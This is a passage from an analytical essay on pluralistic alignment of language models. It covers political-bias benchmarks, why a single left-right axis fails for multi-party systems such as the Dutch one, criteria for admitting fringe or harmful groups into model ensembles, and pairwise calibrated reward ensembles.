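OpenAI began with American English. It writes that early results suggest the main kinds of bias are the same across regions, so the method should work globally, but it gives no figures to support this. The same five kinds of bias may well occur in Dutch or Hindi, but each topic would still need new prompts, and a five-step scale from liberal to conservative has no position for a farmers' party or a party for Catalan independence.

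Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help with the same subject from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A grading model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on current American debates and did not assess international political contexts. It also weighted all topics equally, and writes that an ideal test might weight them by how much they matter to the public.

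Anthropic also uses this axis in training its models. Since early 2024 it has rewarded them for answering so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. A model could fully meet this standard without ever mentioning the position of a religious or regional party.

Neither company has since published results for other countries. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models on its even-handedness test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October 2026, covers live vote counts in the United States and Brazil but still refers to the 2025 test for political bias.

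Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's release in the context of the administration's campaign. That campaign may explain why companies were so keen to publish, but it can't have prompted the tests, because Anthropic had reported political bias results for each of its models since February 2025, five months before the order.

### Why one line cannot hold two disagreements

Take two questions, whether to raise the minimum wage and whether to admit fewer asylum seekers. Suppose that the comments from a left, a centre and a right model lead the base model to the following levels of support:

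| Community model | Raise the minimum wage | Admit fewer asylum seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two numbers in each row add up to 1, so any weighted average of the rows does too. If 70% of a country's people want a higher minimum wage and 70% want fewer asylum seekers, no set of weights can match both figures, because they add up to 1.4. Equal weights give 0.5 for both, which is 20 points too low. If the builder adds a fourth model for people who want both policies, with 0.9 in each column, and splits the weight equally between it and the centre model, the average is 0.7 for both.

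Each opinion in the missing views falls within the range the ensemble covers for that question, so checking one question at a time would not reveal the gap. Every model in the original pool ties the two opinions together, so the ensemble does too. If a user asks it to write a comment for someone who wants both policies, the comment will either misstate that person's view of one policy or be lukewarm about both.

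Feng and colleagues (2023) scored their models on two axes, but the news outlet ratings that define the pool have only one. Research on European politics commonly uses at least two. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) ask models how they would vote on real parliamentary motions, compare the answers with how parties voted, and place models and parties in the same two-dimensional space. The space comes from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate the positions of European parties on economics, culture and other matters.

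Two axes would not be enough everywhere. In Catalonia, a left-wing party and a right-wing party both want independence from Spain, while Spain's Socialists and its main conservative party both oppose it. Disputes in India over reserved university places and public jobs divide caste groups that may agree about taxes. Most Belgian parties campaign only among Dutch speakers or only among French speakers. Nigerian parties have an informal custom of alternating the presidency between the mostly Muslim north and the mostly Christian south, and labeling Nigerian newspapers left or right would be of little use.

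None of the pools described so far has a community model for one side of a conflict like these. The continental models are too broad, since a single African model draws on both northern and southern Nigeria. Adding that model brought the system's answers closer to Nigerian survey averages, but those averages combine both sides' answers and so don't show the conflict.

### The Dutch parties in three boxes

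The table applies the United States left-right axis to the Netherlands, where fifteen parties held seats in parliament before the October 2025 election. It puts ten of them in the boxes where an American-style rater would probably place them. A Dutch political scientist might move one or two.

| Party | Main concerns | Box | What the box hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroenLinks-PvdA | Climate and social equality | Left | Little |
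| SP | Wages and public healthcare | Left | Its scepticism about labour migration and the EU |
| PvdD | Animal welfare and ecology | Left | Its objection to economic growth as a goal |
| DENK | Discrimination against citizens with a migration background | Left | Religious conservatism among some of its voters |
| D66 | Education, Europe and personal freedom | Centre | Its strong support for a right to assisted dying |
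| CDA | Families, churches and local associations | Centre | Its opposition to widening that right |
| VVD | Business and lower taxes | Right | Its liberal position on abortion and euthanasia |
| SGP | Law and government on biblical principles | Right | Its opposition to both |
| BBB | Farmers and the countryside | Right | A conflict between rural areas and cities |
| PVV | Less immigration and opposition to Islam | Right | Its defence of some welfare benefits |

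Grouping Dutch parties into left, centre and right works for some questions, such as cuts to livestock farming, where most of the left would be on one side and most of the right on the other. Assisted dying, however, divides both the centre and the right. A centre model trained on text from both D66 and the CDA would learn from strong supporters and strong opponents, as would a right model trained on text from the VVD and the SGP. If the models summarised their text faithfully, their answers would describe divided groups. If they averaged it instead, their answers would sound undecided, and an ensemble built to show disagreement would omit the clearest one in the debate.

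Giving each box equal weight would also give the two centre parties as much influence as the four parties on the right. Weighting the boxes by votes would correct the totals but wouldn't separate the parties within them.

### What chatbots did with more than two parties

Nobody has published a test of a left-centre-right ensemble on Dutch politics, but the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested something close to the final stage of one. In October 2025 it compared the advice of four chatbots with that of two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which match people's answers to policy statements with parties' positions. The chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one did so in more than 80% (*AP warns*, 2025).

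Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports the watchdog's finding that the chatbots tended to turn any preference for a right-wing party into a recommendation for the PVV (30% of cases) and any preference for a left-wing party into one for GroenLinks-PvdA (25%). D66, the VVD, the SP and the PvdD barely appeared, and the chatbots almost never named BBB, the CDA, the SGP or DENK, even when the voter's positions matched one of these parties perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Of the ten parties in the table, the chatbots therefore favoured one from the left box and one from the right.

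We would expect this from a model that first classifies a person as left or right and then names the best-known party on that side, but the authority's figures don't prove that the chatbots work this way. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were also among the largest parties and probably appeared often in the training text. torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* cites polls that gave the two just over a third of the vote, so size would explain part of the 56%. Size can't easily explain the treatment of the CDA, which was narrowing the gap to the PVV in the polls at the time, according to The Jakarta Post (2025).

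The chatbots were single models from 2025, without any community models. The finding matters for ensembles because a similar general model writes the ensemble's final answer from the community models' comments. If that model reduces ten parties to two, accurate community models won't be enough to correct it.

Newer evidence from Germany is more favourable. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. Following the advice would have brought most respondents' votes closer to their policy views. The benefit was larger for people with little formal education or interest in politics.

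In the same experiment, Atkinson and Saproza compared the advice with a standard proximity model, which measures how far a voter is from each party on each issue and gives more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about one and a half times as often as the proximity model did. Gemini hardly ever recommended Die Linke, a socialist party, or the BSW, which split from Die Linke and combines left-wing economic policy with a restrictive line on migration.

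The BSW holds the position that the three models in the earlier example could not represent. Its absence is consistent with Gemini placing parties on a single axis, but the party was founded only in 2024, so Gemini's training data may also contain little about it. A single axis would not explain the neglect of Die Linke, which is on the left on both questions.

The German and Dutch tests measured different things, so the improvement between them may come as much from the change in method as from a year of better models. Together they suggest that a general model can give many people useful advice in a multi-party system and still leave some parties out almost completely, an omission that an average over all respondents would hide.

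### Should builders keep the line?

There is a good argument for using the left-right axis. Many users already judge AI systems on it. Research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A system that ignored this perception might lose those users' trust. Third-party ratings give the axis clear labels that other researchers can reuse, and a stable test lets anyone compare models from year to year. The country results also support using the axis. An American pool moved the system's answers toward French and German opinion by nearly as much as toward American opinion, and people in many countries describe themselves as left or right.

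These points support using the left-right axis somewhere in the system, at least for American questions, but they don't show that it should organise the whole pool. Hall and his co-authors found that a small change to the prompt could make many models more neutral and more trusted, without any community models. In the country results, a pool built on a different axis might have done as well, since part of the gain with ChatGPT probably comes from averaging.

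Clear labels are also a weaker reason to use the left-right axis outside the United States, where other labels are often better. StemWijzer and Kieskompas record where Dutch parties stand on specific statements, and parliaments publish how parties vote. The votes that Chen and Elderson Nosti use show what the parties themselves did, whereas a news outlet's rating is an outsider's judgment. A builder would still have to find enough text for each party, and small parties write less.

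Bias scores can be compared only within one test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was its least biased model so far, and a month later GPT-5 came fifth of six in Anthropic's test. These results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models and scored different faults from Anthropic's test, but neither result measures bias in general. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues more broadly that the political bias that researchers find in a model depends on the instrument they use.

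Testing with pairs of prompts also becomes awkward with more parties. Two parties make one pair for each topic, and fifteen make 105. A tester could instead compare each party with all the others combined, which needs only fifteen comparisons per topic, but would have to decide what position represents the others.

More detailed pools would add fairly little computation. Feng and colleagues estimate that consulting six small models adds about 10% to the computation of a base model with 405 billion parameters. By the same estimate, ten Dutch party models would add about 17%, and a system that consulted them only for questions about Dutch politics would usually add nothing. Peter and Devlin recommend settling the context of use before deciding whom to align a model with, and one of their two examples is a conversational voting aid. A builder who follows them would need a separate list of communities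 for each country served, and some lists would not include a left or right community.

The builder can test whether the existing list is adequate before making a new one. As the Dutch authority's method suggests, the builder can enter each party's published positions, ask the ensemble which party fits them best, and count how often it names the right one. The builder can then ask the ensemble to comment on behalf of each party and record which community model it consults. If the VVD and the SGP get the same comment on assisted dying, the pool needs another model.

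## Should fringe or harmful groups have a model of their own?

A builder who adds a model for every missing group will eventually reach one that many users would rather not hear from. Discussions of pluralism often treat all such groups alike, although they differ in important ways.

Absolute pacifists, who oppose all war, even in self-defence, hold a rare view, but no evidence refutes it and it denies nobody's rights. Parents who believe that the measles vaccine causes autism hold a false view, since large studies have looked for a link and found none. A movement that wants to strip a religious minority of its citizenship denies other people's equal standing.

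The categories overlap, because the movement probably spreads false claims about the minority, and unvaccinated children can infect others. But each raises a different problem for an ensemble. The ensemble only has to make room for a rare view, and it can show a false claim next to the evidence against it. A demand to take away people's citizenship is not a factual claim, so it can't be corrected with evidence, and the people it targets may be among the users.

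Harmful views aren't always rare. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also cite surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. They count well over two billion adults in countries with such majorities.

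### What the ensemble's designers asked for

In the ethics statement of *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues briefly warn that "hateful fringe communities might also seek better representation", and that someone could train a community model on hateful social media posts and add it to the pool. They ask users to make sure that the system's community models are not engineered for malicious purposes.

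This rule concerns the builder's intentions, so it misses most of the hard cases. It would allow a sociologist to train a model on the citizenship movement's posts to help people understand the movement, because she has no malicious purpose. It would also allow an accurate model of the parents who blame the vaccine. A developer who built a model to imitate a moderate church and slip in insults would break the rule, but nobody would notice without testing the model's comments.

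Feng and colleagues don't say who should do the checking. In practice the job falls to whoever runs the system, usually the same people who chose the pool.

### Five tests on three groups

Law, political philosophy and research on pluralism suggest at least five tests for deciding which groups to admit. The table applies them in an imaginary democracy where 1% of adults are absolute pacifists, 20% blame the vaccine and 8% support the citizenship movement.

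| Test | Pacifists (1%) | Parents who blame the vaccine (20%) | Citizenship movement (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, with a threshold of 5% | Out | In | In |
| Overton window | Probably out | Probably in | Disputed |
| Rawls's reasonable doctrines | In | In | Out |
| Harm or rights | In | Disputed | Out |
| Legality | In | In | Depends on the country |

Size is the easiest test to apply, but it gives the worst results. A threshold of 5% removes the pacifists and keeps the other two groups. Sorensen and colleagues mention a minimum level of support as one way to decide which answers are reasonable, but they don't suggest a number, and the effect of any number depends on the population. Pacifists might meet the threshold in a town with a large Quaker community but not in the country as a whole. The better argument for a threshold is that a very small group may not have written enough text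 to train a model. That is a reason to represent the group in some other way, but it isn't evidence against the group's views.

The Overton window depends on what the public currently finds acceptable. In 1958, a Gallup poll found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. A builder who used the window to choose communities in 1958 would have left out the 4%, and users would have missed arguments that nearly all Americans later accepted. The window can also move the other way, so that a movement that wants to remove people's citizenship becomes respectable.

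Sorensen and colleagues' definition has another weakness, because it accepts an answer with either suggestive evidence or wide support. Read literally, it could admit the vaccine claim on 20% support, without any evidence. They intend the definition for questions with no single established answer, which would exclude the claim, but then someone has to decide which questions are settled.

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), proposed a test that depends on how people treat those who disagree with them. Rawls's reasonable citizens offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if the others do. They also accept that sincere, intelligent people can reach different conclusions about religion and morality, so they don't use the state's power to suppress doctrines that other reasonable people hold. The pacifists pass this test easily, but the citizenship movement fails because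 it wants the state to deny some citizens equal terms.

The parents pass too, since someone can be wrong about medicine and still treat their neighbours fairly. Separately, Rawls wants citizens who are arguing about basic political questions to use scientific conclusions only where they aren't controversial, so the parents could keep their belief but could not use it to justify a law.

Rawls kept his definition of a reasonable doctrine loose because he didn't want to condemn doctrines without strong grounds, so it leaves many cases open, such as a church that supports equal citizenship but teaches wives to obey their husbands. His test concerns which doctrines a just constitution must be able to win over, and people whose doctrines fail it keep their freedom of speech. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a just society should restrict an intolerant sect only when the sect endangers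 free institutions. A builder who uses Rawls's test for a different purpose, deciding whose comments users read, therefore needs a further argument for keeping a group out.

### Who can recognise a harmful view?

A harm or rights test is based on what a view would do to other people. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) tried something similar, using four language models to search a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text, for extremist speech under three definitions.

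The British government's definition of extremism is the closest to a rights test. It covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or make it easier for others to do either. J.M. Berger's definition covers people who believe their group can't survive or succeed without hostile action against another group. Alex Schmid's is partly an Overton test, because it starts from what the moderate mainstream finds unacceptable and then lists traits such as fanaticism and a willingness to use violence.

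The number of documents flagged ranged from 195 to 1,356, and the choice of model affected it as much as the definition did. Under the British definition alone, Llama 3.3 flagged 587 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 195. GPT-4o mini then rechecked the flagged documents. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, closely read 30 that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had classified as extremist. She agreed on ten. Six were hateful but contained no extremist narrative, four were news reports, and one criticised extremism. Four came from political disputes outside Europe and the United States, and she couldn't judge them without knowing the local context.

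The British definition did best, with five extremist texts out of ten, compared with three for Schmid's and two for Berger's. With so few texts, the difference could be chance. Mattheis was also the only reader, so we don't know how often another expert would have agreed with her.

Judging a group should be easier than judging a single document, because a group has leaders, a programme and a record. But a builder who left the decision to a classifier would probably exclude some groups for writing about extremism or opposing it. The classifier could also miss a careful movement. One of the 30 texts was written to make extremist ideas seem normal, and Nikolaev and Mattheis note that writers of such texts often take care not to break any rules. If the citizenship movement called its demand "a review of past naturalisations", a filter for hostile language might miss it.

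The test is also easy to stretch. Doctors can say that the vaccine claim harms children, and governments at war have said that pacifists endanger their neighbours. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the harm can depend on the occasion. A newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, he wrote, but someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. If he is right, a builder can't settle the question once for a whole group. Limiting when the system uses a group's model may make more sense than leaving the model out.

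### Legality, and a floor of facts

A builder who uses legality as the test doesn't have to judge the groups, but the result varies from place to place. Kazeev and Phan report that 67 countries still treat consensual same-sex activity as a crime. A pool that followed local law there might have to leave out gay communities. Over 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit their children at home, so a model of parents who defend the practice would usually be lawful.

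Democracies also disagree about how to treat extremist speech. American law protects most of it, while Germany makes it a crime to incite hatred against ethnic or religious groups. The British government doesn't ban extremist speech as such, but according to Nikolaev and Mattheis it tries not to give extremists a platform, funding or legitimacy. The distinction between banning speech and declining to support it fits the builder's situation well, because a community model is a platform the builder makes for a group.

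None of the five tests deals properly with false views. Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness for all AI systems, with pluralism allowed only above it. The vaccine claim fails on accuracy, however many people believe it. Disagreements about growth and conservation, or about individual freedom and family duty, are above the floor, and a system should present the range of views on them.

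The floor works less well for the citizenship movement. Kazeev and Phan write that their commitments stop an AI system from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. But they define lawfulness as officials applying rules predictably and impersonally, and they accept that a particular law can be unjust. A government could take citizenship from a minority under a law it applied consistently. They also say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, unlike facts. Their floor would need an explicit commitment to equal rights to exclude the movement reliably.

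A workable rule would therefore check whether a group's factual claims are accurate and whether its demands on other people respect their rights. The pacifists pass both tests. A group's rarity would count against it only if the builder couldn't find enough text, and its unpopularity wouldn't count against it.

### Exclusion that nobody announces

Groups can also disappear from a pool without anyone deciding to exclude them. The framework that Ghaffari and colleagues built for Reddit removes private, adult and low-subscriber forums before it collects any text. Some of this filtering is justified, since members of a private forum haven't agreed to let strangers read their posts. But the adult label could also cover a forum where sex workers discuss which streets are safe, which would be relevant to the study's topic of well-being in cities. The paper describes the filter but doesn't list the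 forums it removed.

The later cuts removed more people. The researchers left out users who commented little or in only one forum, put members of the smaller groups into an "other" category that they left out of their metrics, and trained models only on the ten largest groups. A small pacifist forum would have had to pass all four steps, although none of them concerned pacifism.

Filtering each community's text for hate may also exclude ordinary members of the groups that the filter is supposed to protect. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, that common methods of making models less toxic made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority identities.

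Platforms may also have removed some text before the builder collects it. The 30 texts that Mattheis read included a news story about a jihadist attack but no jihadist writing. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have removed jihadist material to comply with official lists of terrorist organisations, which mostly name jihadist groups. The gap could also come from which websites Dolma includes. Either way, a pool trained on text like this would cover right-wing extremists and leave out jihadists, even though its builder never chose to treat the two groups differently.

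The base model can also filter out a community's views. *POW* (2025) told models to play people with extreme political views, and mapped which opinions they would express by recording when they failed to stay in character. If a base model won't express a view, it may leave out a community model's comment expressing that view when it writes the summary. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in how often left, centre and right comments reached the final answer, but they had no fringe model to test.

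Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that pluralistic methods still involve deciding which views are "in bounds", which may silence marginalised ones. They add that some communities, particularly Indigenous groups, don't want developers to collect their opinions at all. A published list of missing groups should therefore separate those that the builder excluded, those that a filter removed and those that asked to stay out. Similarly, Kazeev and Phan recommend that when the law forces a system to omit something, its developer should say so in the answer or, if the law forbids that too, publish a general description of the limits that apply in each country.

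### Between a full voice and silence

A builder can represent a group without letting its model argue for it, most simply by describing the group's view in the third person. Asked about citizenship law, the system could say that a movement wants to remove the minority's citizenship, summarise its reasons, and give the main objections and facts. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) recommends that a model mark any view it expresses as partial and point out where that view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views. The original ensemble requires neither, so a movement's argument could reach users without any sign of where it came from.

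A description written by an outsider can be inaccurate, though. Ziems and colleagues cite research showing that models fall back on stereotypes when asked to simulate demographic groups. The builder could reduce this risk by training a model on the movement's text and showing that model's comments only to the base model, which would report the arguments with their source. Users would learn what the movement really says without a model making the case to them directly.

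When a community holds a false view, the system can separate the false claim from the values that accompany it. A parent may distrust drug companies and want to make medical decisions for their child, and neither position depends on vaccines causing autism. A community model could express both concerns, while the base model adds that the autism claim is false. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has, so that a weak position doesn't look equal to a strong one. They warn that the language models of 2024 were poor at this.

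Another option is to use a group's model only when someone asks for its perspective. A historian or a recruit's mother might want to know what the movement tells new members, but a recruit could ask the same question, and the system can't reliably tell them apart. Ziems and colleagues worry that steerable models will create personal echo chambers. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule out steering towards hate speech. A compromise would be to answer such requests by describing the movement's views along with the objections to them.

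A builder can also keep a model out of the public system and give access only to researchers or moderators. *IYKYK* (2025), for example, is about using language models to decode the private vocabulary of extremist groups, which moderators have to understand before they can enforce any rule. A model good enough to imitate propaganda is also useful for producing it, so the builder would have to control who can copy the model.

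The system may sometimes do better to give a neutral answer or refuse. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a paper on ensembles that can limit outliers without naming groups, recommends this for highly contested questions. It also warns that too many refusals make a system less useful and that neutral wording can hide bias.

If the system estimates public opinion, it has to count harmful groups whether or not it quotes them. Suppose 95% of the citizenship movement's supporters favour ending refugee admissions, compared with 20% of everyone else. The movement is 8% of the population, so overall support is 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.20, or 26%. An ensemble without the movement would estimate 20%. A pollster needs the 26% figure, and can get it from survey data without having a model write the movement's arguments.

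Reporting the 26% is safer than acting on it. Sorensen and colleagues note that a distributionally pluralistic model would also repeat harmful opinions if they were common. A system that sampled its answers in proportion to public opinion would give about one user in twelve the movement's answer as its own advice.

### What inclusion might achieve, and what it might cost

Including a fringe group's model could help other people understand the group. A local official who wants to know why parents refuse a vaccine needs their real reasons, which a general model may simplify. Standard preference training can also silence minority and contrarian views, according to research cited in *PERSPECTRA* (2026). That supports giving pacifists a model, but it doesn't show that every silenced view deserves one.

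Leaving a group out doesn't remove its ideas from the system. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 in their sample contains extremist narratives or hate speech. At that rate, Dolma, which has about five billion documents apart from code, would contain about 2.5 million such documents, or 250,000 if the estimate is ten times too high. Much of the same text probably went into other companies' models. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove it from training data or keep it with added context.

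Supporters of inclusion also argue that it builds trust, and that exclusion turns a group into martyrs. Nobody has yet tested whether people with fringe views trust an ensemble more when it includes them. The closest evidence on martyrdom comes from bans on online forums. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied two hateful forums that Reddit closed in 2015. Many of their users left Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two banned communities to their own websites. Both became less active, but one, a forum of Trump supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

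Bans seem to reduce a group's reach, but they may also harden the members who remain. Refusing to build a community model is a milder step, because members can still meet and publish what they like. They may resent it anyway, particularly if they discover the exclusion by accident.

The main drawback of including a group is that it can amplify the group's views. If a builder adds the citizenship movement to a pool of six equally weighted models, the movement gets a seventh of the total weight, nearly twice its share of the population. The same weight would give the pacifists 14 times their share. This may be justified for the pacifists, because it lets users consider an argument they might never have met. The movement's extra weight would lead to more advocacy against a minority that did nothing to invite it, and a member of that minority who asked about passports could get an argument for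 taking theirs away.

Repetition adds to the harm. Kazeev and Phan cite psychological research suggesting that false claims feel truer when people hear them repeatedly. An ensemble that includes the vaccine claim as one side of every answer on childhood illness would repeat it to a very large audience, even if it always added a correction. Nikolaev and Mattheis fear that a model that mentions extremist texts without proper commentary will gradually make them seem normal, though they don't measure this effect. Training on hateful text can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

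On balance, the evidence favours giving rare groups a model by default, and including groups with false beliefs as long as the system checks their factual claims. The evidence for not giving harmful groups a public model is thinner, because no published experiment compares an ensemble that speaks as such a group with one that only describes it. Until someone runs that experiment, describing the group seems the better default, because it preserves most of what users could learn from the group and avoids most of the harm to the people it targets.

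### How democracies exclude political parties

Democratic states have faced a similar question for decades, and some have answered it in law. Germany's constitution says that a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order, or to endanger the country's existence. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban such a party, and only at the request of the government or either chamber of the legislature. At least six of the eight judges must agree. The court has banned two parties, a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

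In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the NPD, a small far-right party. It found the party's aims unconstitutional but saw no realistic prospect of the party achieving them. Legislators then changed the constitution so that such parties could be denied state funding, and in 2024 the court excluded the party, by then called Die Heimat, from that funding for six years. Germany thus has an option between giving a party a full voice and silencing it, which is to let the party campaign without public money.

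Other democracies draw the line elsewhere. Spain's Supreme Court banned Batasuna, a Basque party, in 2003 because of its links to the armed group ETA. The United States has no procedure for banning a party. Parties in countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights can challenge a ban at the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 1998 that Turkey had wrongly dissolved the United Communist Party, and in 2003 that Turkey had been entitled to dissolve Refah, an Islamist party that had won the most seats in the 1995 election. Refah's popularity didn't protect it from a ban, and meeting a size threshold likewise wouldn't be a sound reason to admit the citizenship movement.

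In the German procedure for banning a political party, one body makes the accusation and another decides. The party knows the criteria in advance and can defend itself, and the court publishes its reasons. The builder of an ensemble usually writes the criteria, applies them and hears no defence. A builder doesn't need a constitutional court, since leaving out a model doesn't take away citizens' political rights the way a party ban does. But one company's system may answer questions for more people than live in Germany, so its exclusions can still matter a great deal.

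The NPD ruling also shows a limit of the comparison. The court could tolerate the party because it was too weak to be dangerous. In an ensemble with equal weights, a weak group counts as much as a strong one, so the builder would be giving it reach it had failed to win itself. A builder can therefore reasonably refuse a public model to a group that a democracy would allow to stand for election, much as Germany lets Die Heimat campaign but denies it state funding. The builder should tell the group about the decision and explain it, since the group can't appeal against an exclusion it doesn't know about.

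## Can a system be pluralistic without anyone naming the groups?

Some researchers think the builder should not list groups at all. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Daniel Halpern and three colleagues object that a list assumes each group has stable, coherent preferences that carry over from one question to the next. They argue that preferences shift with context, that two people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups supply too little data for training. For example, six boundary rules put Ruth, the retired bus driver, in six different groups, but a system that learned directly from people's judgments would not have to decide whether she is a conservative or a public transport enthusiast.

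### Matching shares of opinion

Developers usually train a single reward function, the model that scores answers during training, on all annotators' judgments. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), researchers who want several reward functions usually cluster the annotators by demographics or inferred preferences and fit one function to each cluster. Halpern and colleagues instead look for a weighted set of reward functions without clustering the annotators. For each pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that prefer one answer should match the share of people who prefer it, a property they call pairwise calibration.

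Take a question x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and let p* be the share of people who prefer y₁. The share of the ensemble that prefers y₁ is

p̂ = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)]

where r_j is reward function j and α_j is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the last term is 1 if r_j scores y₁ higher and 0 if it doesn't. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² is at most ε. The average runs over questions and over pairs of answers that a base model writes.

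Suppose 70% of Ruth's city prefer answer A, which recommends closing the main street to cars, and 30% prefer answer B, which recommends leaving it open. A single reward function has to score one of them higher. If it scores A higher, the ensemble's share for A is 100% and the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. The error falls to 0 with two functions, one with weight 0.7 that scores A higher and one with weight 0.3 that scores B higher. On another question, 60% prefer answer C to answer D. The same two functions can only produce shares of 0%, 30%, 70% or 100%, so they miss by at least ten points. Three functions with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 match both questions if only the first two score A higher and only the last two score C higher.

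Developers can then train a separate language model on each function. None of these models represents a community that anyone has named, but developers can use them much as Modular Pluralism uses its community models, by showing all their answers, merging them, choosing one or sampling them by weight.

### How many functions, and how to find them

Halpern and colleagues prove that the ensemble can be small. Suppose we draw k people at random, build a reward function that copies each person's preferences, and weight the functions equally. If a share p* of the population prefers one answer to another, the share in the sample has variance p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error, averaged over all pairs, is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one possible draw does that well. An ensemble of about 1/(4ε) functions, or O(1/ε), is enough to keep this error within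 ε.

As with the sample size for an opinion poll, the number of functions needed does not grow with the population. For an ε of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points, 25 functions are enough. Reducing the typical error to five points takes 100.

The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it, since nobody can observe a person's complete preferences. Finding a perfect ensemble is hard even with a single question, m possible answers and exact knowledge of how many people prefer each answer to each other one. In that case, a perfect ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions always exists (at most 46 for ten answers). But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find one in a reasonable (polynomial) time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

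They therefore use a shortcut. They train one reward model on the observed vote shares, calculate its error, train a second model on the remaining error, readjust all the weights, and repeat. This requires datasets that record how annotators split, but many datasets record only the majority's choice.

A well-calibrated ensemble could still contain a function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues score each function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a randomly chosen pair of answers. They call a function an outlier if its score exceeds β times the best achievable score by a margin that depends on ε. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that removing them raises the typical miss from √ε to at most √ε + 1/(β − 1).

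The guarantee is loose for contested questions. In the dataset where annotators agreed most, the majority averaged 84%, so even the best function disagrees with about 16% of judgments. If β is 7, a function would have to disagree more than 100% of the time to count as an outlier, which is impossible. If β is 5, the proof allows the cut to remove a quarter of the weight and add 25 percentage points to the typical error. The score also measures how unpopular a view is, not how harmful it is. The cut could remove either a function that captures absolute pacifists or one that captures a movement against a minority's citizenship, and because neither has a name, nobody would know which view the builder had removed.

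### What the ensembles learned

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3:

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Who judged each pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | Two crowdworkers and two experts | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Ten reward models | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | Three to five skilled annotators | 74% |
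| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 annotators on average | 84% |

On questions held back from training, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six models. The single model was handicapped because it had to pick a side every time. A model that predicted "70%" could also match the shares, but it wouldn't contain separate viewpoints from which to answer.

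The models within each ensemble also ranked answers differently, but it's less clear that the differences are about values. For the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, Halpern and colleagues took the answer that each of the first five reward models ranked highest among 100 candidates. All five answers were cautious and neutral. One said that interpretations vary widely, another emphasised spiritual guidance, and a third was a single short sentence. None took the position of a believer or an atheist. Halpern and colleagues present the lack of contradictory extremes as a good sign, but it would be a failure in an ensemble meant to show religious disagreement.

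Calibration also applies to the scores, not to the language models trained on them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that this training can narrow a model's behaviour even when the reward supports a wider range of answers.

### Any twenty people

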